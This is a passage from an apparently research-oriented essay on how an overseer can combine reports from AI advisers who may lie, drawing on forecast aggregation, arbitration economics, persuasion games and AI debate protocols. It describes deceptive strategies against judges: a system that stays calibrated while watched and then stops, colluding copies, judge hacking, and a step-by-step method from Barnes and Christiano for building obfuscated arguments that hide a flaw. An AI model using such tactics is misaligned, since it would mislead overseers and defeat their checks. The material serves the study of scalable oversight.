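The case for ignoring advisers assumes that the judge doesn't know how their reports are related. A judge who has watched the same advisers for a long time may do better. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two weather forecasters. Both are calibrated, meaning that it rains on a third of the days when a forecaster reports 1/3 and on two thirds of the days when that forecaster reports 2/3.

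| | First third of days | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forecaster 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Forecaster 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Implied chance of rain | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Forecaster 2 is calibrated, so the chance of rain in the first stretch is 2/3. Forecaster 1 is also calibrated, so it rains on a third of the days in the first two stretches combined. All of that rain falls in the first stretch, so the middle stretch must be dry. Someone who prepares for rain exactly when the forecasters disagree makes the right choice on 7 days out of 9, compared with 6 out of 9 for someone who follows either forecaster. Averaging the forecasts would hide this pattern, because the average is 1/2 on the days when the chance of rain is 2/3 and 1/3 on the days when it never rains.

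The judge in this example needs a record of the forecasts but not of the weather. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if forecasters are exactly calibrated, a judge who uses the joint pattern of their reports can guarantee at least as much as one who follows the best single forecaster. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, study how to build one new calibrated expert out of several. They give efficient methods if the new expert may randomise its reports, but show that without randomisation the problem is computationally intractable in general, even with two experts.

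All of this depends on calibration, which an overseer cannot assume in a system that might be deceptive. A deceptive system could stay calibrated while the judge keeps records and then stop.

### Following an adviser at random

The best-source strategy doesn't determine which source to follow when all are equally good. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025) study this case in *A Random Dictator Is All You Need*. Their advisers are honest and equally accurate, and each recommends yes or no. The judge knows how accurate they are but not how their errors are correlated. The proposed rule, the random dictator, is to follow one adviser picked at random. Since the advisers are equally accurate, this amounts to following the best source, and no other rule guarantees more.

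When advisers' errors are correlated, a majority vote can be less accurate than a randomly chosen adviser. Suppose five advisers are each right 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 68% of the time. But the advisers could instead all be right a third of the time and split the rest of the time, with two right and three wrong. Each would still be right 60% of the time on average, but the majority would be right only a third of the time. A randomly chosen adviser is right 60% of the time in both cases. Majority voting is far from optimal in the setting that Arieli and colleagues study.

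Arieli and colleagues also measure regret, which is how much worse a rule does than a judge who knows the correlation. In the example with five advisers, such a judge would never be wrong. If the true answer is yes, either five or two advisers say yes, and if it is no, either none or three do, so the count reveals the answer. The random dictator is guaranteed to be right only 60% of the time, so its regret is 40 percentage points, and the majority's is about 67. They prove that with enough advisers the random dictator is the only rule that minimises regret in the worst case. With two advisers it can fail to do so, although its guarantee is still the highest possible.

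When two advisers disagree, a judge can do better than a coin toss by also asking each adviser to predict what the other will recommend. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (Pan, Chen and Kong, 2023) presents a rule that gives more weight to the adviser with the more accurate prediction. This rule keeps worst-case regret to 0.1682, lower than the coin toss does, but the advisers must answer both questions honestly.

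The random dictator selects one adviser's answer at random, so its expected output is the average of all the answers. If three of five advisers say yes, it produces a yes with probability 3/5, which is also the mean of their reports when yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The two methods have the same expected L1 loss, the absolute distance between the output and the truth. If the true answer is yes, reporting 60% gives a loss of 0.4, while a random pick gives a loss of 1 two times in five, or 0.4 on average. Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, point out that simple averaging is therefore optimal under this loss for a judge who reports a probability. Under squared error, the mean has a lower expected loss, 0.16 against 0.4, because squared error is strictly convex.

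### When some advisers lie

Guo and Kong extend this model by letting up to *k* of the *n* advisers lie. The liars know the true answer, see what the honest advisers report and can coordinate. The judge sees how many advisers gave each answer but not who gave which. As long as the share of liars is not too large, the best rule under L1 loss is the truncated mean, which drops the *k* lowest and *k* highest reports and averages the rest. When the judge must make a decision instead of reporting a probability, the best rule is to drop the same reports and follow one of the remaining ones at random.

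Suppose the true answer is yes, and two of ten advisers lie while the other eight are honest and right 90% of the time. If all eight honest advisers say yes and both liars say no, the judge drops two reports of each kind. Six yes reports remain, so the lies have no effect. The liars do damage only when honest advisers are wrong too. In the worst case, six of the eight honest advisers are wrong together 13.3% of the time, and none are wrong otherwise. When the six are wrong, the judge sees eight no reports and two yes reports, and all six reports left after trimming are no. Someone who knew the correlation and saw only the honest reports would still answer correctly, so the whole 13.3% counts as regret. If the judge took a simple mean of all ten reports, the regret could be as high as 28%.

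Let *e* be the chance that an honest adviser is wrong and *g* = *k*/*n* the share of liars. The formula that Guo and Kong derive for the truncated mean's worst-case regret is then equivalent to

regret = *e* + *e*·*g*/(1 − 2*g*).

The first term is the regret with no liars, and the second is the regret that the lies add. The table gives the total for honest advisers who are right 90% of the time, when both answers are equally likely and equally easy to get right.

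| Share of advisers who lie | Worst-case regret |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.100 |
| 10% | 0.113 |
| 20% | 0.133 |
| 30% | 0.175 |
| 40% | 0.300 |

Only the share of liars matters, so a hundred advisers with twenty liars are no safer than ten with two. Regret reaches 0.5 when about 44% of the advisers lie. Guo and Kong find that beyond this limit, the best rule is to give the same answer whatever the advisers report. If honest advisers are right only 60% of the time, the limit drops to one liar in six advisers.

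The judge also has to know *k*, and regret grows roughly in proportion to any mistake about it. Under squared error, the best rule has a similar shape but never reaches 0% or 100%, and the judge also needs to know the base rate of each answer and the accuracy of the honest advisers. A judge who knows none of this can do no better than report 50% every time.

The approach extends to questions with more than two answers, as long as liars are rare enough. Suppose ten advisers diagnose tuberculosis, five sarcoidosis and two lymphoma, and up to three may be lying. The judge removes three votes from each diagnosis, or all of them if there are fewer than three. This leaves seven votes for tuberculosis and two for sarcoidosis, so picking one of the remaining votes at random gives tuberculosis with probability 7/9.

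Guo and Kong also tested their rules on AI models. They trained 100 image classifiers on different samples from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and had each judge whether a picture showed a given kind of object, such as a cat. They then added liars that always contradicted the majority of the honest models. Following a random model that survived trimming was about 96% accurate. Following a random model without trimming did poorly, and its accuracy fell as the number of liars rose. Majority voting was about as accurate as trimming, despite its poor worst case, because most of the honest models were right about most pictures and their errors were far less harmful than the theory allows.

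The guarantees also require honest advisers to be alike. Guo and Kong describe a group in which one honest adviser knows the answer and the others know only that both answers are equally likely. A single liar can imitate the expert while giving the opposite answer. The judge then sees one adviser certain of yes, one certain of no, and the rest reporting 50%. The reports are the same whichever answer is true, so no rule can beat reporting 50%, however many honest advisers join the group.

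### Two advisers and one liar

A debate between an honest debater and a liar looks much like that group without the bystanders. Guo and Kong do not model debates, so applying their work to one is an inference. With two advisers, one of them a liar, trimming the lowest and highest reports leaves none. The share of liars, *g*, is one half, which makes the denominator 1 − 2*g* in the regret formula zero.

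A different formula would not help. If tuberculosis is the right diagnosis, the honest debater reports tuberculosis and the liar reports sarcoidosis. If sarcoidosis is right, they swap. Either way, a judge who sees only the anonymous answers has one report for each disease. A rule that uses only those answers cannot distinguish the two cases, so it cannot do better than the judge's opinion before the debate. If the judge starts from even odds, picking a debater at random is right half the time, and averaging the two reports gives each disease a probability of 50%. Whether the protocol selects or averages makes no difference until the judge considers the debaters' arguments.

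Experiments that assign the debaters opposite answers build this situation into the protocol. One side always defends the wrong answer, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that an answer has a defender. Knowing which system gave which answer would help only if one system were known to be more reliable. The judge could then use the best-source strategy and always follow that system, say A, but this is the same as the OpenTrust protocol, and A would lose nothing by lying.

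Adding a third adviser makes trimming possible again. If at most one of the three lies, dropping the lowest and highest reports leaves the majority answer. When honest advisers are right 90% of the time, that answer is wrong at most 20% of the time, because it can be wrong only if at least one of the two honest advisers errs. Honest advisers need to be right more than 75% of the time for this guarantee to beat a coin toss. The guarantee also depends on the advisers not all lying together. Three copies of one model may share whatever makes it deceptive, in which case the judge should count them as three possible liars rather than one.

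With only two debaters, the judge has to rely on the content of their arguments, which these models leave out. The advisers in the models submit only a signal, a recommendation or a probability, and the judge cannot ask for reasons or put one adviser's objection to the other. In the clinic example, the doctor would not hear A's point about the negative sputum test or B's reply that the test misses many infections. In a debate, if a laboratory culture has grown tuberculosis bacteria, B can show the doctor the result, and A has no equivalent evidence for sarcoidosis. How much debate helps therefore depends on how often the honest side can produce evidence that the judge can verify and the liar cannot match.

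The models also leave out incentives. Guo and Kong assume that honest experts tell the truth. Arieli and colleagues assume that advisers want the same outcome as the judge, and consider truthful reports natural if, for example, advisers do not know how the judge will use their reports. Training in effect teaches advisers the judge's rule, because it reinforces whatever reports score well under it. For instance, an adviser rewarded for pulling an average towards its own answer can gain by overstating its estimate, even if it has the right answer.

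## What debaters gain from exaggerating under each rule

An adviser who knows how the judge will use a report can tailor the report to that use. Labour economists have studied this problem in wage disputes, where a union and an employer who cannot agree hand the decision to an arbitrator. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may devise any settlement, which is a form of combining answers. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must adopt one side's last offer unchanged, which is a form of picking a winner. Each rule gives the parties a different reason to overstate their case.

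### Splitting the difference

Suppose everyone knows the arbitrator always awards the midpoint. If the employer offers a 4% raise and the union asks for 8%, the award is 6%. If the union asks for 12% instead, the award is 8%. Each extra point in the demand adds half a point to the award, whatever the employer does, so the union always gains by asking for more. The employer likewise gains by offering less. In *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration*, Powers (2018) describes the usual complaint about conventional arbitration, known as the chilling effect, which is that parties who expect a compromise take extreme positions instead of negotiating.

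Advisers can fall into the same pattern without any stake in the outcome. Suppose A believes a quantity is 100, B believes it is 120, and each wants the mean of their reports to be right. When B reports 120, A reports 80 to bring the mean down to 100. B then reports 160 to bring it back up to 120, A answers with 40, and so on. If reports cannot go below zero, A eventually reports zero, B reports 240, and the mean stays at 120, whether or not B is right. A truncated mean reduces the incentive to exaggerate, but it needs more than two advisers.

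### Making the arbitrator choose

Stevens (1966), in *Is compulsory arbitration compatible with bargaining?*, proposed final-offer arbitration as a remedy. The labour economist David Bloom explains it as a trade-off in which a union that demands more gets more if the arbitrator picks its offer, but is less likely to have its offer picked.

How far should each side go? In the standard model, the arbitrator has an ideal award in mind and picks whichever offer is nearer to it. The parties don't know the ideal, but both know that it follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The employer offers *a* and the union asks for *b*, which is higher. The employer wins if the ideal falls below the midpoint, (*a* + *b*)/2. Let *F* be the probability of that, and *f* the probability density at the midpoint. The expected award is then

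*a*·*F* + *b*·(1 − *F*).

If the union raises its demand by a small amount, it gains that amount whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1 − *F*. But the midpoint also moves up by half as much. The union therefore loses some cases it would have won, at a rate of *f*/2, and each one costs it the whole gap *b* − *a*. The best demand balances the gain against the loss:

1 − *F* = (*b* − *a*)·*f*/2.

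The employer faces the same trade-off in reverse, which gives

*F* = (*b* − *a*)·*f*/2.

Both equations can hold only if *F* is one half, so the two offers lie at equal distances on either side of *m*. The gap between them must then be 1/*f*. The density of a normal distribution at its mean is 1/(*s*√(2π)), and so

*b* − *a* = *s*√(2π) ≈ 2.5*s*.

Selection limits exaggeration but doesn't remove it. In a 1983 result that Powers credits to Brams and Merrill, each offer is about 1.25 standard deviations from the award the parties expect, and the arbitrator's ideal award falls outside the range between the offers only about 21% of the time.

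The gap depends entirely on how uncertain the parties are about the arbitrator. If they knew the arbitrator's ideal exactly, *s* would be zero and both would offer it, as Vincent Crawford pointed out in 1979. Debaters therefore have reason to make bolder claims when a judge's reactions are hard to predict. A predictable judge also carries a risk, because the offers centre on what the parties expect the judge to think, so a known bias shifts both offers.

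Selection also loses some of what the arbitrator knows. In equilibrium, the chosen offer has a mean squared error of (π/2 − 1)*s*², or about 0.57*s*², relative to the arbitrator's ideal award. The midpoint of the same two offers is always *m*, which has a mean squared error of *s*². Picking the nearer offer therefore follows the arbitrator's judgment more closely than splitting the difference does, but an arbitrator who could impose the ideal award would have no error.

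Brams and Merrill later proposed a hybrid called combined arbitration. If the arbitrator's ideal lies between the two offers, the nearer offer wins. Otherwise, the arbitrator imposes the ideal. A more extreme demand then gains the union nothing when the ideal is more extreme still, because the union would get the ideal anyway. If the ideal is normally distributed, this reduces the incentive to exaggerate enough that, in theory, both offers converge on *m*.

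### When the arbitrator has a view of the merits

The case against conventional arbitration assumes that the arbitrator mechanically splits the difference. *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration* (Farber, 1981) argues that awards near the midpoint are weak evidence that arbitrators do this. If the parties expect an award of about 6%, they will make offers on either side of 6%. An arbitrator who ignores both offers and awards 6% on the merits will then appear to have split the difference.

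In *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, Farber and Bazerman (1984) varied the facts and the offers independently to separate the two explanations. They sent 25 invented wage disputes to practising arbitrators, and 64 returned usable answers. For each dispute, the arbitrators stated the raise they would award if free to choose and the offer they would pick if they had to pick one. The awards they chose freely fitted a weighted average of the offers and an "appropriate award" that depended only on the facts. The facts carried more weight as the offers moved further apart. *Arbitrator decision making*, which also analysed awards by 64 arbitrators in 25 simulated cases, reports that the facts outweighed the offers in every case.

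An example with invented weights shows how exaggeration can backfire when an arbitrator gives offers less weight the further apart they are. Suppose the facts support 6%, and the arbitrator averages that figure with the midpoint of the two offers. The midpoint has a weight of 50%, minus 5 percentage points for every point between the offers. The employer offers 5%. If the union asks for 11%, the offers are six points apart, so their midpoint of 8% has a weight of 20%. The award is then 6.4%, the most the union can get. If the union asks for 15%, the midpoint has no weight and the award is 6%, whereas an arbitrator who split the difference would have awarded 10%.

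The employer's best reply to a demand for 11% is to offer 1%. The offers are then ten points apart, the arbitrator ignores them, and neither side can gain by changing its offer. Both sides have exaggerated more than they would in many final-offer cases, yet the award is exactly what the facts support. This works only because the arbitrator can assess the facts independently. A judge overseeing a stronger AI system may have no independent estimate, and would then be much closer to the arbitrator Stevens worried about, who mechanically splits the difference between the offers.

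Arbitrators who were free to compose their own award sometimes chose one side's offer instead, as happened in about a quarter of the free awards that Farber and Bazerman collected. They attribute this to disputes in which both offers were too high or both were too low for the facts, and many arbitrators were reluctant to go outside the range between them. Real parties would rarely make such offers.

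### What happened in real disputes

New Jersey passed a law in 1977 that sent unresolved police pay disputes to arbitration. The parties could use conventional arbitration if both agreed, and otherwise had to use final-offer arbitration. *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (Ashenfelter and Bloom, 1983) collects the results of the first three years. It reports offers and awards as percentage increases in total compensation.

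| | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean employer offer | 5.01 | 6.51 | 5.70 |
| Mean union offer | 7.14 | 8.29 | 8.54 |
| Share of final-offer cases won by the union | 68% | 65% | 73% |
| Mean final-offer award | 6.63 | 7.57 | 8.10 |
| Mean conventional award | 6.55 | 8.59 | 8.26 |
| Standard deviation of final-offer awards | 1.19 | 1.48 | 1.41 |
| Standard deviation of conventional awards | 2.23 | 2.32 | 2.14 |

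The unions won about two thirds to three quarters of the final-offer cases. In 1979 and 1980 their offers were close to what arbitrators awarded when free to choose, while the employers' offers were two points or more below that. Ashenfelter and Bloom conclude that the arbitrators applied the same standards under both systems and that the unions won by making cautious offers. The 1978 data fit their model less well, which they put down to confusion in the law's first year. Likewise, a debater's high win rate is weak evidence that the judge is biased towards it.

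The offers were also closer together than the formula predicts. The gap was between 1.8 and 2.8 points, but it should have been between 5 and 6 if *s* were the standard deviation of the conventional awards. Part of the variation in those awards reflects differences between towns that both parties could see, so the parties were less uncertain than the standard deviation implies. They may also have been risk-averse, which leads to less extreme offers. The comparison between the two systems is imperfect because the parties chose which one to use.

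Stevens wanted final offers to push the parties into settling, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1987) reports much higher settlement rates where the law required final-offer arbitration. In the laboratory, Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992) found at least as many disputes under final offers as under a comparable conventional system.

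Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, had 48 pairs of students bargain over a number that divided $2 between them. A computer acted as the arbitrator and drew its preferred number from a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 60. The formula for final-offer arbitration predicts offers of 425 and 575. Conventional arbitration produced the fewest disputes and combined arbitration the most, although combined arbitration was supposed to bring the offers together. Dickinson suggests that both sides were too optimistic about what the arbitrator would decide.

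The timing of the offers may explain part of the conflict. Most experiments made the parties negotiate first and submit final offers only if they failed to agree. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) also tested having the parties submit offers before negotiating, which matches the default rules of the American Arbitration Association. Compared with conventional arbitration, the dispute rate was 15 percentage points higher when negotiation came first but slightly lower, by 4 points, when offers came first. One party in the experiment knew more about the case than the other, as is common in real disputes.

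Two AI systems that settle early may have fallen into the agreement trap, so a high settlement rate is not in itself an advantage for oversight.

### Whole packages or separate issues

When a dispute involves more than one issue, as most do, an arbitrator can choose one side's entire package or the better offer on each issue. Stevens warned that packages could leave the arbitrator with two extreme and unworkable proposals. Powers argues the opposite, using a model in which the values of two issues are added together and the arbitrator picks the package closer to an ideal pair of awards.

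Suppose the parties are equally uncertain about both issues, and the arbitrator's ideal awards on the two issues have a correlation of 0.5. When the arbitrator rules on each issue separately, every offer is 1.25 standard deviations from the expected award. When the arbitrator must choose one party's whole package, the distance falls to about 1.09, because an extreme demand on one issue can lose a party both.

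The drawback of packages is a more variable result. By Powers's formulas, the variance of the total award is 50% higher in this example, but the formulas treat the two separate rulings as independent. If the arbitrator's ideals are correlated, the rulings will be too, and the increase shrinks to 12.5%. Powers counts the extra variance as an advantage because it gives the parties more reason to settle, but a doctor choosing between two treatment plans would count it as a disadvantage.

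In the clinic, if B is far ahead on the diagnosis, B can propose a poor or self-serving dose and still have its whole package chosen. Choosing issue by issue prevents this. But Powers's model assumes that the values of the issues add up, which is not true of drugs that interact, such as rifampicin and prednisone.

### Why a zero-sum reward encourages exposure

Unlike a union, which cares how large the raise is, a debater in the scheme of Irving and his co-authors cares only about winning. The rewards are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. For example, if the judge gives A's answer a probability *p*, A might earn *p* and B might earn 1 − *p*. These rewards always total 1, but subtracting 1/2 from each would make them total 0 without changing either debater's incentives.

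Suppose A knows of a flaw in B's argument, and pointing it out would raise *p* by 0.1. A gains 0.1 by speaking and B loses 0.1, so no agreement to stay silent could leave both better off. Now suppose the two systems instead write a joint answer and each earns the judge's rating of it. If exposing the flaw would lower the rating from 0.9 to 0.6, both do better by keeping quiet. A protocol that merges answers and rewards its contributors this way needs some other source of criticism.

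Under a zero-sum reward, debaters gain from any objection that sways the judge, including a false one. Training on this reward helps only if true objections generally sway the judge more than false ones do. Otherwise, it leads to judge hacking.

A reward for winning also changes how debaters exaggerate. In the arbitration model, each side moves away from *m*, the judge's expected opinion, because a more extreme offer is worth more if it wins. If the parties cared only about winning, both would offer *m*. Debaters who can choose their own answers therefore have a reason to tell the judge what the judge already believes. Assigning them opposite answers prevents this, but they can still overstate their evidence and confidence.

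### When opposed advisers reveal the truth

Economists have asked more generally whether a decision-maker learns more from advisers with opposed interests. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied interested parties who can withhold facts but cannot falsify them. Competition between such parties can bring out the truth, because a fact that hurts one side usually helps the other. If A hides a culture result that favours tuberculosis, B has a strong incentive to produce it.

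In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2022) reach a similar result for advisers who commission evidence, such as rival lobbyists who pay for studies of a climate bill. Each lobbyist chooses the design of their study, and the politician sees every design and result. Either lobbyist could commission a study that settles the question, so neither will accept a worse payoff than full disclosure would bring. The game is zero-sum, so neither can get a better one. If the studies left the politician in doubt, at least one lobbyist could usually do better with a more revealing study. Outside a few special cases, the politician therefore learns the whole truth in every equilibrium.

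Ravindran and Cui find that zero-sum competition can leave the decision-maker with less information when the advisers can choose from only a very limited set of studies. They also point to models by Kartik and co-authors (2017) and by Emons and Fluet (2019) in which competition reduces disclosure. Cost matters in Emons and Fluet's model, where presenting a verifiable fact is costly. An AI debate with a strict word limit may have a similar problem, since a debater must choose which evidence to include.

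AI debaters can also lie. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) models two sources with opposite biases that observe the same fact and may misreport it, with a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Adding an opposed source restrains the first but introduces distortions of its own. The decision-maker benefits if the new source's penalty for lying is large enough. Otherwise, one source can be better than two, because a sufficiently sceptical decision-maker can get almost the whole truth from a single biased source. In debate, the penalty comes mostly from the chance that the opponent exposes the lie and the judge understands why it is false.

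Truthful advisers can gain by staying silent, even in a zero-sum contest. *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) models two advisers who report whether a changing system is in state 0 or state 1. They cannot lie, but they choose how often to report each state. One wants the receiver to believe 1, and the other wants it to believe 0. The receiver believes 0 by default and listens only if reports of state 0 are frequent enough to make the reports worth following.

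A few reports of state 0 from the second sender help its opponent, because they make the receiver willing to listen and so let the first sender use more of its limited budget on reports of state 1. The second sender does best either by saying nothing or by using its whole budget. At one threshold, it gets the same reward either way, although the receiver is strictly better off if the second sender speaks. A zero-sum reward makes the senders opponents, but it doesn't give either of them a reason to care how much the receiver learns.

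The receiver can sometimes remove the incentive to exaggerate by committing to a decision rule in advance. In *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026) study sellers who each know the quality of their own product and want the buyer to choose it. If the buyer picks whichever product looks best, the sellers may have reason to mislead. Teja and colleagues prove that the buyer can always commit to a rule, possibly a randomised one, under which honesty is an equilibrium and the buyer gets the highest possible payoff. This result requires the buyer to know how likely each combination of qualities is, and the sellers to commit publicly to how they will report. An overseer of AI systems could commit to a rule, but would rarely know those probabilities.

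### Contests in which exaggeration helps the average

A protocol can also reward a single winner and then use everyone's answer. In a winner-take-all forecasting contest, the closest forecast earns the whole prize, but the organiser may care only about the average of all the forecasts. Lichtendahl and co-authors showed in 2013 that such contests encourage forecasters to misreport, which can make the average more accurate.

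This can happen because honest forecasters all rely on the same public information. Suppose a quantity varies around a known mean with a variance of 1, and each of ten forecasters also gets a private reading with an independent error of variance 1. Each forecaster's best forecast is halfway between the known mean and their reading. But when the organiser averages the ten forecasts, the average counts the public information ten times and stays too close to the known mean. Its expected squared error is 0.275.

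A contest makes the halfway forecast less attractive, because many rivals will be close to the known mean, so a forecaster who moves away from it has less competition. If all ten move three quarters of the way to their private readings, each forecaster's expected squared error rises from 0.5 to 0.625, but the error of their average falls from 0.275 to about 0.119. Exaggerating too much makes the average worse, and its error rises to 0.475 if they move one and a half times the distance. With only two forecasters, moving three quarters of the way reduces the average's error only from 0.375 to about 0.344.

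The average improves because each exaggeration starts from an honest private reading, and the errors in those readings partly cancel. But an adviser who wants a particular answer to win, as the union does, will exaggerate towards that answer whatever their own reading shows.

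## Formal debates that settle a dispute by checking one claim

A judge who has to pick a winner may pick the better speaker. The theory of debate includes rules meant to prevent this. They narrow a large disagreement, step by step, to one claim small enough for the judge to check directly. That check decides the whole dispute, so eloquence should make no difference.

### Narrowing a disagreement

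Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, the prover, says there are 19 primes up to 64. The right number is 18, and the other debater, the challenger, disputes the claim. The prover must split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong. The challenger picks a half with a wrong count, the prover splits that half the same way, and they continue until a single number is left.

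| Range in dispute | Prover's count | True count | How the prover splits it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 2 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 | |

The prover now has to defend the claim that 51 is prime. The judge finds that 51 is 3 × 17, so the prover loses. The judge has had to do only a few additions and test one number. Doubling the range adds one more split, so a dispute about the primes up to a million takes about 20 splits. A prover who always gives true counts cannot lose, because every half the challenger picks has a correct count.

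The same method works for a long simulation. The prover gives the simulation's state at the halfway point, and the challenger says which half contains the mistake.

Irving and his co-authors prove that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. (A polynomial amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.) One such problem is finding perfect play in Go with a turn limit. For each problem in the class, there is a judge who needs only polynomial time and reaches the right answer if both debaters play optimally for a polynomial number of turns. A judge who checks a single system's answer, with no opponent to challenge it, can only handle problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, a class that computer scientists believe is smaller.

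The theorem assumes that the judge's final check is correct and that the debaters play optimally, which can take unlimited computing power. Irving and his co-authors call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

### How little the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so it matters how much of a debate they must read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure this by the number of bits the judge looks at, which they call debate query complexity.

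Their main technique is cross-examination. Any fixed computation can take the form of a circuit, a network of gates that each compute one bit from two others. The prover writes down the value of every gate. The challenger then accepts the result or names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of that gate, its value and its two inputs. Naming one of *s* gates takes log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) bits, so the judge reads

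log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3

bits in total. For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 23.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They put this number at around 20 for a question a million bits long. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, no debate can reduce the number much further, even if the judge chooses at random what to read.

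These results cover only how much the judge has to read. The prover may have to write an enormous transcript, and the proofs again assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime example, the challenger could always pick the half with the error because it knew the true counts. Computing those counts for numbers of up to 200 binary digits would take roughly 2<sup>100</sup> steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. A realistic challenger might have good reason to think the total is wrong without knowing which half is wrong.

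Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters can create this situation on purpose. They had people debate physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are flawed and neither side knows which.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A standard test shows that the number has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater argues that it has none by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. Anyone who could reliably tell would be able to factor the number, and RSA encryption depends on that being infeasible.

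Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could learn to distrust that particular argument, but the arguments from the physics debates were harder to tell from honest ones. They describe how to construct such arguments. The debater picks a subclaim that sounds reasonable, is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer.

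Suppose an obfuscated argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw. A randomly chosen step is sound 999 times in 1,000, and in an honest argument of the same length every step is sound, so the judge can't tell the two apart without checking a large share of the steps. If the judge must accept an argument until someone locates a flaw, the obfuscated argument wins. If general doubt is enough to defeat an argument, a dishonest challenger can defeat any long, honest argument by insisting that it must contain a mistake.

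Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaws in it. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps fail.

### Writing out every step

One way to counter obfuscation is to make the prover write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies debates in which the honest side has limited computing power. In outline, the prover writes its reasoning in small steps that a person could check, the challenger goes through them and names a wrong one, and the judge rules on that step alone. Obfuscation fails because the challenger can see and check every step.

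Under suitable conditions, the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the basic version, the honest debater's work on a task of *T* steps is proportional to at most *T* log *T*, which is not much more than doing the task. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the task is. In a related result for people whose judgments vary randomly, the honest debater wins with high probability instead of always.

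Suppose a model drafts a legal contract and justifies every passage in writing. A human rater would read only a small, fixed number of sentences, whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand. This helps during training. Once the model is in use, no person needs to take part, and the user trusts the draft unless the challenger points out a flaw.

These debates require a complete argument that people can check and that the model can produce. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the checkable version can be far too long to write even when the model's own reasoning is short. Similarly, Barnes and Christiano note that an expert can have good grounds for 90% confidence in many answers without being able to write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. An AI system might recognise tuberculosis reliably after seeing thousands of similar cases and still have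 no such argument.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

The other repair lets a debater express doubt without locating the flaw, which requires rewarding debaters for accurate probabilities instead of wins. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. The higher figure looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, so a judge who picks the better forecast afterwards favours the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule that gives honest probabilities the highest average score.

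Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, build a full protocol around such payments. It replaces the challenger with an estimator, which assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator states the probability that the answer is yes, and the prover earns more if that probability favours its answer.
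2. The prover splits the question into subclaims whose truth or falsehood would settle it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they go together.
4. The prover earns a reward if these probabilities are inconsistent with the estimator's earlier figure and the prover correctly said whether that figure was too high or too low. A wrong call costs the prover.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

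The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. The stakes rise each round, so an estimator that gives false probabilities early loses more when the prover catches it than it gained before.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers an argument with ten steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each step a 90% chance of being right and the conclusion no chance at all. These figures are consistent, because the estimator is certain that one of the ten steps is wrong. The prover must now pick a step and say whether 90% is too high or too low. If it says "too low", it gains 0.1 when the step is right and loses 0.9 when the step is wrong, for an expected reward of

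0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" earns nothing on average either.

An honest estimator has a similar guarantee against dishonest provers. For any prover strategy, there is an estimator strategy that keeps the prover's average reward close to what its share of correct answers warrants, and that needs only moderately more computing power than the prover's strategy. The computing power the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number must stay small.

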